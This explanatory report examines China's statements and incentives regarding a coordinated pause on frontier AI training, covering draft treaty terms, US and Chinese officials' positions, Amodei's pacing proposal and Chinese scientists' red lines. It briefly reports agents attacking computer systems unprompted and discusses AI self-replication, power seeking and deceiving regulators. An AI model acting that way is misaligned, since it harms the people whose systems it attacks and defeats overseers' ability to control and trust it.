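# China's incentives and stated positions on a coordinated frontier AI training pause

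## What a training pause would ask of China and why critics expect refusal

A training pause, or moratorium, is an agreed halt to training AI models above a stated size or capability, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It would apply to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, and most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese. People who favor a pause mostly fear loss of control, in which nobody can correct or stop an AI system. Since 2023, critics have argued that China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat, so a pause would bind only the countries that complied.

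Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and later to run it. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a stock of chips in equivalents of a reference chip, usually Nvidia's H100. Proposals for a pause usually set their limits in compute because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

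Compute is also where China is weakest. US export controls, in force since October 2022 and often changed, restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This has caused a chip shortfall, meaning that China can make or obtain fewer AI chips than it would buy without the controls. The best Chinese models also trail the best American ones by some months, a lag called the capability gap.

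The effect of a pause on the gap between the United States and China depends on its form. A freeze would preserve the gap by holding each side at its present level, while a ceiling would set the same limit for everyone, so a side that starts below it may still catch up. Suppose the largest American training run had used 100 units of compute and the largest Chinese run 30. A freeze would keep them there, but a ceiling at 100 would let China more than triple its largest run if it could find the chips. News headlines might call either policy "a pause," but a Chinese official could reasonably reject the freeze and accept the ceiling.

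Pacing, a milder idea than a pause, means slowing frontier development by agreement without stopping it. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts of this kind. They left the mechanism undefined, according to the Center for American Progress report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

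### What one draft treaty would require

Most calls for a pause are too vague for Beijing to accept or refuse. An exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. It proposes a halt that could last decades, which makes it one of the more demanding proposals. The United States and China would accept the same obligations and run the halt together through an Executive Council, on which each would hold a veto.

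| China would have to | Terms in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Stop | New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Any research that a joint technical body bans, from a list that covers better training methods, AI chip design and chip fabrication. |
| Declare | Every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, with its code and data. Within 120 days, the location, type and number of AI chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with an update at least every 90 days. Every planned transfer of AI chips, 14 days ahead. |
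| Open to inspection | Each declared run, which needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each declared cluster, continuously. Chip factories. Suspected secret sites, up to 20 times a year, within 24 hours of a council decision. |

The draft's training limit is low enough to forbid the Chinese company DeepSeek from repeating training runs it has already done. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. They set the limit that low because better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by roughly a factor of three each year. The draft combines a ceiling on new training, lower than what both countries have already used, with something closer to a freeze on existing models, which each side may keep but alter only slightly. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the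 costs of their plan, whereas a Chinese reader worried about a permanent second place would expect an American draft to protect that lead.

Chip holdings would be harder to account for. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the prohibited training threshold, so the draft does not regulate smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. On their assumptions, 100,000 of these chips in one place would cross the threshold in under three hours. Beijing would have to register the smuggled chips and so admit to having them, and American inspectors would be checking the register against an estimate that spans a factor of ten. Scher and colleagues argue that intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but that it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000,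 and that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

Two further clauses would matter more to China than to the United States. China is building its own chip industry to escape the export controls, and the draft's restrictions on fabrication research could stop that industry from advancing much further. In exchange, sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need consensus on the council, so Washington could block them. China would give up some hope of self-sufficiency for access to foreign chips, and it could lose that access if the agreement broke down.

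The inspections are intrusive, but searching a suspected secret site requires consensus on the council, so either government could veto a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's spies, satellites and informers to make up for this. They do not expect the governments to sign soon, writing that as of mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They sketch a slower route that begins with joint declarations and crisis channels and only later limits training.

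### The objection since 2023

The argument over China took its present shape in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors," and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It named no country and gave no plan for getting one to take part.

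Critics objected within days. Daniel Castro warned in *The Sky Is Not Falling*, a March 29 statement from the think tank ITIF (2023), that a pause meant "allowing China to gain an advantage." If the big American companies all stopped, the technology investor Daniel Petre asked, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" (Fortune, 2023). A week later Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed a six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). He preferred to gather everybody at once to discuss guardrails. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected instead that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and he did not want them to (Axios, *AI's great "pause" debate*, 2023).

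Castro and Schmidt assumed that Chinese developers would continue training. That is a fair assumption if only Americans pause, but it does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both sides. The Future of Life Institute replied on March 31, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that nobody wins by building a system they may be unable to control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The second argument works only for a short pause. Scher and colleagues, who want a long one, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt, and they conclude that China must be part of the agreement from the start.

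By 2026 the US government had taken up the commentators' objection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China, said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. He considered the risk of being wrong about China unacceptable because, if it pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter," as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). President Trump gave a different reason for resisting limits on AI. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said that same month he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that holds that view might decline a pause even if China offered one.

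The objection contains two predictions: that China will not join a pause, and that it will join but not comply. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Evidence about the first includes what Chinese leaders have said and proposed, how their negotiators behave, and what China would gain or lose under a freeze or a ceiling. The second depends on how Beijing has kept earlier commitments and how likely inspectors would be to catch a violation.

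The predictions that China would refuse a pause and that it would cheat on one are also in tension. A government that planned to cheat would have good reason to sign, since its rival would stop training while it continued. If a government refuses because the limits would hurt it, it presumably expects to have to obey them. To hold both predictions, a critic has to argue that China would reject an agreement with strong inspections but would sign, and then break, one with weak inspections.

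Chris McGuire makes the best current case for both predictions in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He thinks China is "extremely unlikely to agree" to anything that would really constrain its effort to close the gap with the United States, which he puts at eight months, because its leaders fear falling further behind more than they fear terrorists getting dangerous models. His main evidence is the only official AI safety dialogue held under Biden, in 2024, to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also argues that a signed agreement would be impossible to verify and that China would probably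 not abide by it, given its poor record on arms control and its strategists' habit of describing arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. His prediction that China would refuse is better supported than his prediction that it would cheat. One meeting is thin evidence, but the motive he describes is plausible and he was close to the events. He gives less support for his claim about verification, and Scher and colleagues give detailed reasons to think that inspectors could at least find the large sites. His forecast also holds only as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal, and he wants Washington to change both conditions by tightening the chip controls.

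### Who speaks for China

Both sides of this dispute quote "China," but the speakers they quote differ enormously in rank. The most senior are Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and his few colleagues on the party's Politburo Standing Committee. Nobody below them could commit the country to a limit on a technology that the party treats as strategic. A treaty ratified by China's legislature would bind the state in law, and a joint statement with an American president would bind it politically. A speech by Xi does neither, though it sets the line that everybody else repeats. When Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026 and called for AI that is "always under human control," he gave officials permission to discuss the subject but no position on how large a training run should be.

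The foreign ministry and the commerce ministry come next. Their statements are official, but they carry out policy that others have decided. The foreign ministry conducts negotiations and issues position papers. The commerce ministry answers American export controls and administers China's own, so its statements about AI are often about chips. In McGuire's story of the 2024 meeting, the diplomats who recited a complaint about export controls were probably following instructions, and they could not have settled a compute limit on the spot even if they had wanted to. Their conduct is good evidence of what Beijing cared about most that year, but weaker evidence of what it would never accept.

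The Chinese government can use state media to float terms that it can later disown, because what they publish isn't binding. Shortly before the September 2026 talks, the state broadcaster CCTV posted two principles for any discussion with Washington. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States should first show that its rules worked on its own companies, and the post named Anthropic as the offender. The Center for American Progress reports that observers widely read the post as Beijing's conditions, but it cautions against reading too much into one post.

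The Chinese voices that foreigners hear most often carry less authority than state media. Advisers at universities and state think tanks may draft papers that leaders read, and in unofficial dialogues (the "Track 2" talks between scientists and former officials) they can say things that a serving diplomat cannot, but they have no authority to commit anyone. Scientists who sign international statements speak for themselves, however eminent they are. Companies can make promises only about their own behavior, and the government can override them. Their behavior still matters because a pause would have to change it, but a Chinese executive's vow to keep building is weak evidence of what would happen if the party ordered a stop.

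Even a public refusal from the right level can mislead, because it may be an opening bid. American officials say they cannot pause unless China does, which makes Chinese consent valuable. Since China wants relief from export controls, it has little reason to consent before talks begin. The CCTV post fits this pattern. Its tone was hostile, but the Center for American Progress judged that its second demand was mostly met already, since state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028.

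A public endorsement from Beijing would be weak evidence that it would accept a pause. While Washington rules one out, Beijing can praise restraint knowing that nobody will ask it to stop anything. A country that is behind also has an extra motive to praise limits that would affect the leader first. Beijing's statements deserve weight if making them insincerely would hurt its interests, for example if they gave a figure for the largest permitted training run, disclosed how many chips China has, or consented to foreign inspectors in a Chinese data center.

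## What the Chinese government has said about limiting frontier AI

Chinese officials have warned publicly about losing control of AI since at least July 2023. An ambassador gave the warning that year, and by July 2026 Xi had given it too. Their proposals have stayed much vaguer than their warnings. MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty described earlier, gathered the main statements in a July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Because MIRI wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a halt, it picked encouraging passages and shortened several of them, so they are close to the strongest case that China is willing to agree to one.

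| Statement | What the speaker or signatories wanted | What it commits China to |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN, at the Security Council, 18 July 2023 | Testing of AI throughout its life cycle, so that people have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" | Nothing |
| Foreign ministry, Global AI Governance Initiative, 20 October 2023 | An international institution to govern AI, within the UN framework | Supporting talks about one |
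| China, the United States and other countries, Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safe design, development and use of AI | Cooperating on risks that cross borders, in ways the signatories left open |
| Ding Xuexiang, vice premier, at Davos, 21 January 2025 | "Robust rules" in place of "reckless competition among countries" | Joining discussions of such rules under the UN |
| Li Qiang, premier, in Shanghai, July 2025 | A global framework with broad consensus, "as soon as possible" | Working toward one |
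| Foreign ministry, Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | "A widely recognized safety governance framework" | Working toward one |
| Xi Jinping, in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "forestall loss of control" | Nothing specific, though other officials now have to follow this line |

None of the seven passages comes from a treaty, and no official endorses a training pause or a ceiling on compute or capability in any of them. MIRI had good reason to quote any such endorsement it found, so there probably wasn't one before July 2026.

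Zhang came closest to calling for a pause when he asked for a "stop button" at a Security Council briefing on AI and international peace. He also asked for warning systems, a guarantee that machines would not kill autonomously, and regulation to keep the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse." In that setting, the stop button sounds like an engineering requirement that whoever runs an AI system be able to shut it down. It could also mean that governments should be able to halt development, since Zhang wanted testing over the whole life cycle, which includes training. Even on that reading, he asked only for the ability to stop. Governments could build that ability, with a register of data centers and a legal power to switch one off, and then let training go on for years.

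Ding, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, said at Davos that if countries kept competing recklessly, the world would see a "gray rhino," a large and obvious threat that people ignore until it charges. People who favor a pause say much the same thing. But Ding offered talks under the United Nations with every country and all the relevant international organizations. Talks on that scale are slow, and most of the participants would have no frontier AI development to pause. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the world's frontier computing power at 90%, so an agreement between those two governments would cover nearly all of it.

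Beijing has its own reasons to prefer international talks that include more countries. On June 5, 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries" and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). China's plan for global governance also calls on the West to share AI technology with poor countries, as *MAD problem* notes. Chinese officials therefore tend to present safety rules and wider access to the technology as parts of one bargain. An American proposal that pairs safety rules with less access for China directly conflicts with that position.

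Xi's speech has the most authority of the seven. He said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and concluded that safeguards had to improve constantly. A supporter of a pause would conclude from the same observation that AI should advance more slowly. All four tools Xi listed are ways of managing a technology while it develops, although a law could in principle contain a training limit. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, later wrote an article that similarly called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

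Some Americans doubt that these statements are sincere. In *MAD problem*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China's stated concerns are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad." The speeches alone are not enough to tell whether he is right, because China would lose nothing by making them even if the speakers didn't believe them. But they show that a Chinese negotiator could discuss loss of control without departing from the party line, which would not have been clear in early 2023.

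### The report that Chinese diplomats floated a pause

The official silence on a pause has one apparent exception. On May 9, 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, The Economist reported in *MAD problem* that Chinese diplomats "have floated the idea of 'pausing' AI development." If true, this would be the best single piece of evidence against the prediction that China would refuse a pause. But the report is only half a sentence long and gives no names, date, place or document.

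The Economist's claim might loosely describe the stop button that Zhang, a diplomat, mentioned in public. It might also have come from an event at the US Capitol in late April, which the article describes just before the claim. At that event, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it, but neither is a diplomat. Yi Zeng also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, but as an individual scientist. The remaining possibility is that a serving diplomat said something privately to someone who told The Economist.

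A private remark would matter somewhat, since governments often test ideas privately before endorsing them in public, but it would also be easy to disown. MIRI's memo, published two months after the article, includes no such proposal from a diplomat, so the public record probably doesn't contain one. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed. The Economist gave it little emphasis and wrote in the same article that neither side wanted to slow its own development and risk giving the other an advantage.

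### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

Until September 2026, nobody with much influence over frontier training had asked China to help slow it down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did so on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

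He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. Now he thought that even an extra year or two, spent on making models safe, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and watch how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
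2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles to such coordination.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that proved possible and with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

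Amodei proposed pacing, and he wrote explicitly that it did not mean halting training. He seemed to be asking much less of China than MIRI does. China would join at the third step, probably after the democracies had agreed on terms among themselves, although he acknowledged that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Beijing was angry about what Amodei wanted Washington to do to China in the meantime. He asked the US government to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking tools, act against chip smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from remotely renting computing power in foreign data centers, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wanted action against Chinese laboratories for distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s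 calls to slow AI* (2026). He expected these measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years," in a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

Amodei's plan would be worse for China than a freeze, because American companies would slow down somewhat, Chinese companies would slow down more for lack of chips, and the gap would grow. He seems to think American companies can take their time only if nobody is close behind them, which would make the chip controls a condition of pacing. That may correctly describe American incentives, but it also means that China would bear part of the burden of the slowdown before anyone had asked for its consent. Amodei admitted part of the difficulty. He wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, ABC News reported, and he told CBS the next day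 that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay that weekend, but the US government did not. Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before the essay appeared. Trump blamed the calls to slow down on "very negative forces" exaggerating the danger, and said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to The Straits Times. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. So Beijing was responding to three American businessmen, not to an offer from the US government.

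### How Beijing replied

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the official answer at the ministry's regular press conference on September 14. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports him saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI." He did not say whether AI development should slow down.

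Foreign reports made the reply sound more like a refusal. An American news report excerpted in *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026), a Society of Environmental Journalists page, said Guo accused the American executives of spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in "malicious competition." The official English version names nobody. Guo was plainly talking about the executives, since a reporter had asked him about Amodei's essay, but the ministry, at least in English, left itself room to discuss the idea with someone else later.

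Several readers also thought that China's commerce ministry had replied to Amodei's essay. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, and mocked the ministry for treating a personal blog post as White House policy. The words he quoted almost certainly come from a statement that the ministry issued on September 9, three days before Amodei published the essay. The ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) answers three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) and ABC News both treat the statement as a response to that accusation.

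The ministry's statement still gives the fuller account of what Beijing wanted that month. The ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. In the same closing paragraph, it acknowledged that the industry faced recurring risks and said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States on equal terms. Its conditions for talking about AI risk concerned equal treatment and an end to pressure on Chinese companies, and it did not mention the pace of development.

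The harshest language came from the Global Times, a state-run tabloid. It isn't the government, but it would be unlikely to attack a position that the leadership had decided to support. In a September 13 editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI whose real purpose was to hold back China's development and shut China out of global governance. It also used loss of control as a reason to include China, arguing that excluding the country would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development," The Straits Times reported.

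### What the objections were aimed at

Most of the Chinese objections were to Amodei's terms. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, thought Beijing would ask the obvious question of "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute (ABC News). Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a more advanced counterpart, and *MAD problem* connects this wariness to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers pressed on China in the nineteenth century.

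Beijing had signaled the same objection before Amodei wrote. The CCTV-affiliated post of August 30, which set out conditions for talks with Washington, said that the line between security threats and technological competition "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties," as quoted in Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Amodei's proposal two weeks later fit these conditions very poorly. He drew the line himself, putting chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation on the security side, and he runs the company that the post had singled out for bad behavior.

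Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation once people see its product as decisive for national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's growing competition from cheap Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download. The Global Times made a similar case, drawing largely on American sources, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's accusation that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic would profit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. But Beijing could not use it against the same proposal from a government or the UN, because it concerns only Amodei's motives.

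Objections to slowing down itself were surprisingly rare. The clearest came from Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times report of September 16. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said, adding that they all want their rivals to slow down while they keep going. American critics make the same prediction about China, with about as much evidence. Ma also thought that calls for a slowdown come from leaders whose lead is shrinking. The same report cited a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7 percent ahead in performance, and people who believe they are about to catch up will not want to stop before they do.

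Qi's report also shows how hard it might be for any American to satisfy this kind of critic. Its experts held that the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused a moratorium both aimed to contain China. If both positions count as containment, an American proposal can't persuade such a critic on its merits. An official who reasoned this way would need a concession, most likely on chips, before taking the safety argument seriously.

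Foreign analysts were more willing than Chinese officials to say that China would refuse. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as core to its sovereignty and has spent years narrowing the gap, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Su's judgment is plausible, but it applies only to a pause on American companies' terms.

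The September exchange therefore reveals little about how Beijing would answer an offer that bound both countries equally, but it does give the critics one piece of evidence. Guo could have welcomed a slower pace and condemned only the chip controls. China would have given up nothing by doing so while Trump was refusing to slow down, and Washington would have looked like the obstacle. A government that wanted a slowdown, or only wanted credit for seeming to want one, had good reason to respond that way, but Guo defended development instead. This evidence is weak, because a spokesperson would avoid committing Xi to anything ten days before his scheduled meeting with Trump. Still, it suggests that the Chinese government wants safeguards and a say in the rules but has no evident wish to slow down.

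### China's own safety framework

In the same week, China published the third edition of its national AI safety governance framework, which lists AI risks and suggests measures against them. The new edition covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International. These are close to the dangers Amodei had described a few days earlier. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The framework is better evidence of concern than a speech abroad, because its readers are mostly Chinese developers and regulators, whom Beijing has no need to impress.

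It is unclear whether anyone could use the third edition to stop a training run. The first two editions, from 2024 and 2025, were guidance and carried no penalties. None of the experts quoted on the third edition mentions a compute threshold, a license to train or a power to order a halt. The third edition names recursive self-improvement as a risk, which gives regulators a reason to ask a company what it is doing, but they would need some other authority to make the company stop.

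China's binding rules have mostly dealt with AI products and what they do in public. The government has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says the government regulates AI in repeated small steps, and that in 2026 officials turned from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does. That shift brings regulation closer to addressing the dangers of agents, but a model can be dangerous before its release, and a register of products would not show a training run in progress.

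The lack of a formal power to halt training probably matters less in China than it would elsewhere. Su argues that Beijing's central control over infrastructure and commerce may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster. The leadership could very likely make a company stop training without citing the framework. Standing rules would matter more to a foreign government, which would want to know in advance what level of training triggers a halt and who gives the order. Wang doubts that either Beijing or Washington is prepared for a loss-of-control incident.

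### The proposals of November 30

Three more proposals appeared on November 30, 2026, and they differ in how well they answer Beijing's September complaints. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) hardly answers them. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." Most of the essay is about American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, a risk that China's framework had also identified by then.

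Amodei announced that Anthropic had now put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Ma had said in September that no company would slow itself down. A skeptic in Beijing could reply that the delay is short and a company in the lead can spare the time, but the delay does make it harder to claim that the American companies only want others to stop.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to what China might accept. They suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such a limit would stop the leader first, so Beijing could hardly call it a plan to widen the American lead, unless export controls kept Chinese companies from ever reaching it.

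Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the third proposal. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes China, to seek a "Manchester Compact." According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal avoids two of the September objections because it doesn't come from an American company and China would help write the terms. Burnham's central demand is also nearly identical to Xi's phrase about AI "always under human control," so China could endorse it without contradicting anything it has said since 2023. Accepting independent checks would be a bigger step, since China doesn't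 offer to let outsiders examine its models or data centers in any of the official passages that MIRI collected.

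## What Chinese scientists, advisers and companies say and do

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have endorsed outside checks that Chinese officials do not offer. They have asked governments to register large training runs, let independent auditors examine frontier developers, and enforce red lines for all AI systems. Some of these scientists advise the government, so people who favor a pause often cite them. But in December 2026 other senior advisers publicly rejected a slowdown, and Chinese companies have promised much less than the scientists want.

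### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

The most eminent Chinese scientist to warn about advanced AI is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech as one of the strongest warnings by a Chinese scientist. The conference is the country's flagship AI event, so Yao evidently didn't expect the subject to get him into trouble.

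Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has come closest to supporting a pause. In 2023 he signed both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said nobody had "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk, according to MIRI. Xue Lan, on the same panel, instead complained that existing international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

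Xue runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He usually talks about institutions, although he and Yao co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems." His position is probably more typical of worried advisers than Zeng's.

Chinese experts who worry about catastrophe may still not welcome an American proposal. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust to "address the existential risks of AI," but in September 2026 questioned Anthropic's commercial motives.

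### What the unofficial dialogues agreed

The scientists' most detailed proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded in October 2023 with the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yao signed the statements from its first three meetings, in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to the list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

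The participants in Oxford recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system," including every copy of it, if it crossed one. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that a model would not cross these lines, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, a research center at Berkeley. They left the lines to be defined later, and the Beijing meeting in March 2024 agreed on five, listed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

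| Red line | What the signatories would forbid |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance." This includes building new systems as capable as itself or more so. |
| Power seeking | Actions by a system "to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Help with weapons | A substantial increase in anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons convention |
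| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines |

A company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the first line, provided that engineers approved and assisted each step. The lines on cyberattacks and deception are stricter because they make no exception for human approval.

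To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold. International auditors would judge each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing these audits. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

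Whether this amounts to a pause depends on the standard of proof. A regulator who required mathematical proof that a large model will never deceive anyone would stop frontier training, because no developer can provide it, while a regulator who accepted good test results would let training continue. The signatories did not choose between these standards, which probably made it easier for people with different views of a pause to sign.

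IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, goes further. It describes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. Above such a threshold, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case "prior to further training or deployment." A safety case is a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that a system is safe. This requirement would pause one model at one company until the experts were satisfied. For the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks." Neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement sets a fixed ceiling on training compute or a date for everyone to stop.

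The Venice signatories also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into ways for one state to verify another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. They named independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The chip mechanisms could be awkward for Beijing, which would have to trust monitoring devices inside American chips. The signatories proposed that international teams develop and stress-test such methods together, and acknowledged that much of what they described did not exist yet.

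The Chinese participants seem to have helped shape this text. Two months before Venice, several Chinese institutions published a paper describing AI safety as a global public good, and Singer and colleagues identify Xue as its lead drafter. Other Tsinghua researchers have continued to work on how to check claims. Dong Ting, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants Chinese and American scientists to work out how outsiders could test a model without seeing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a company's trade secrets.

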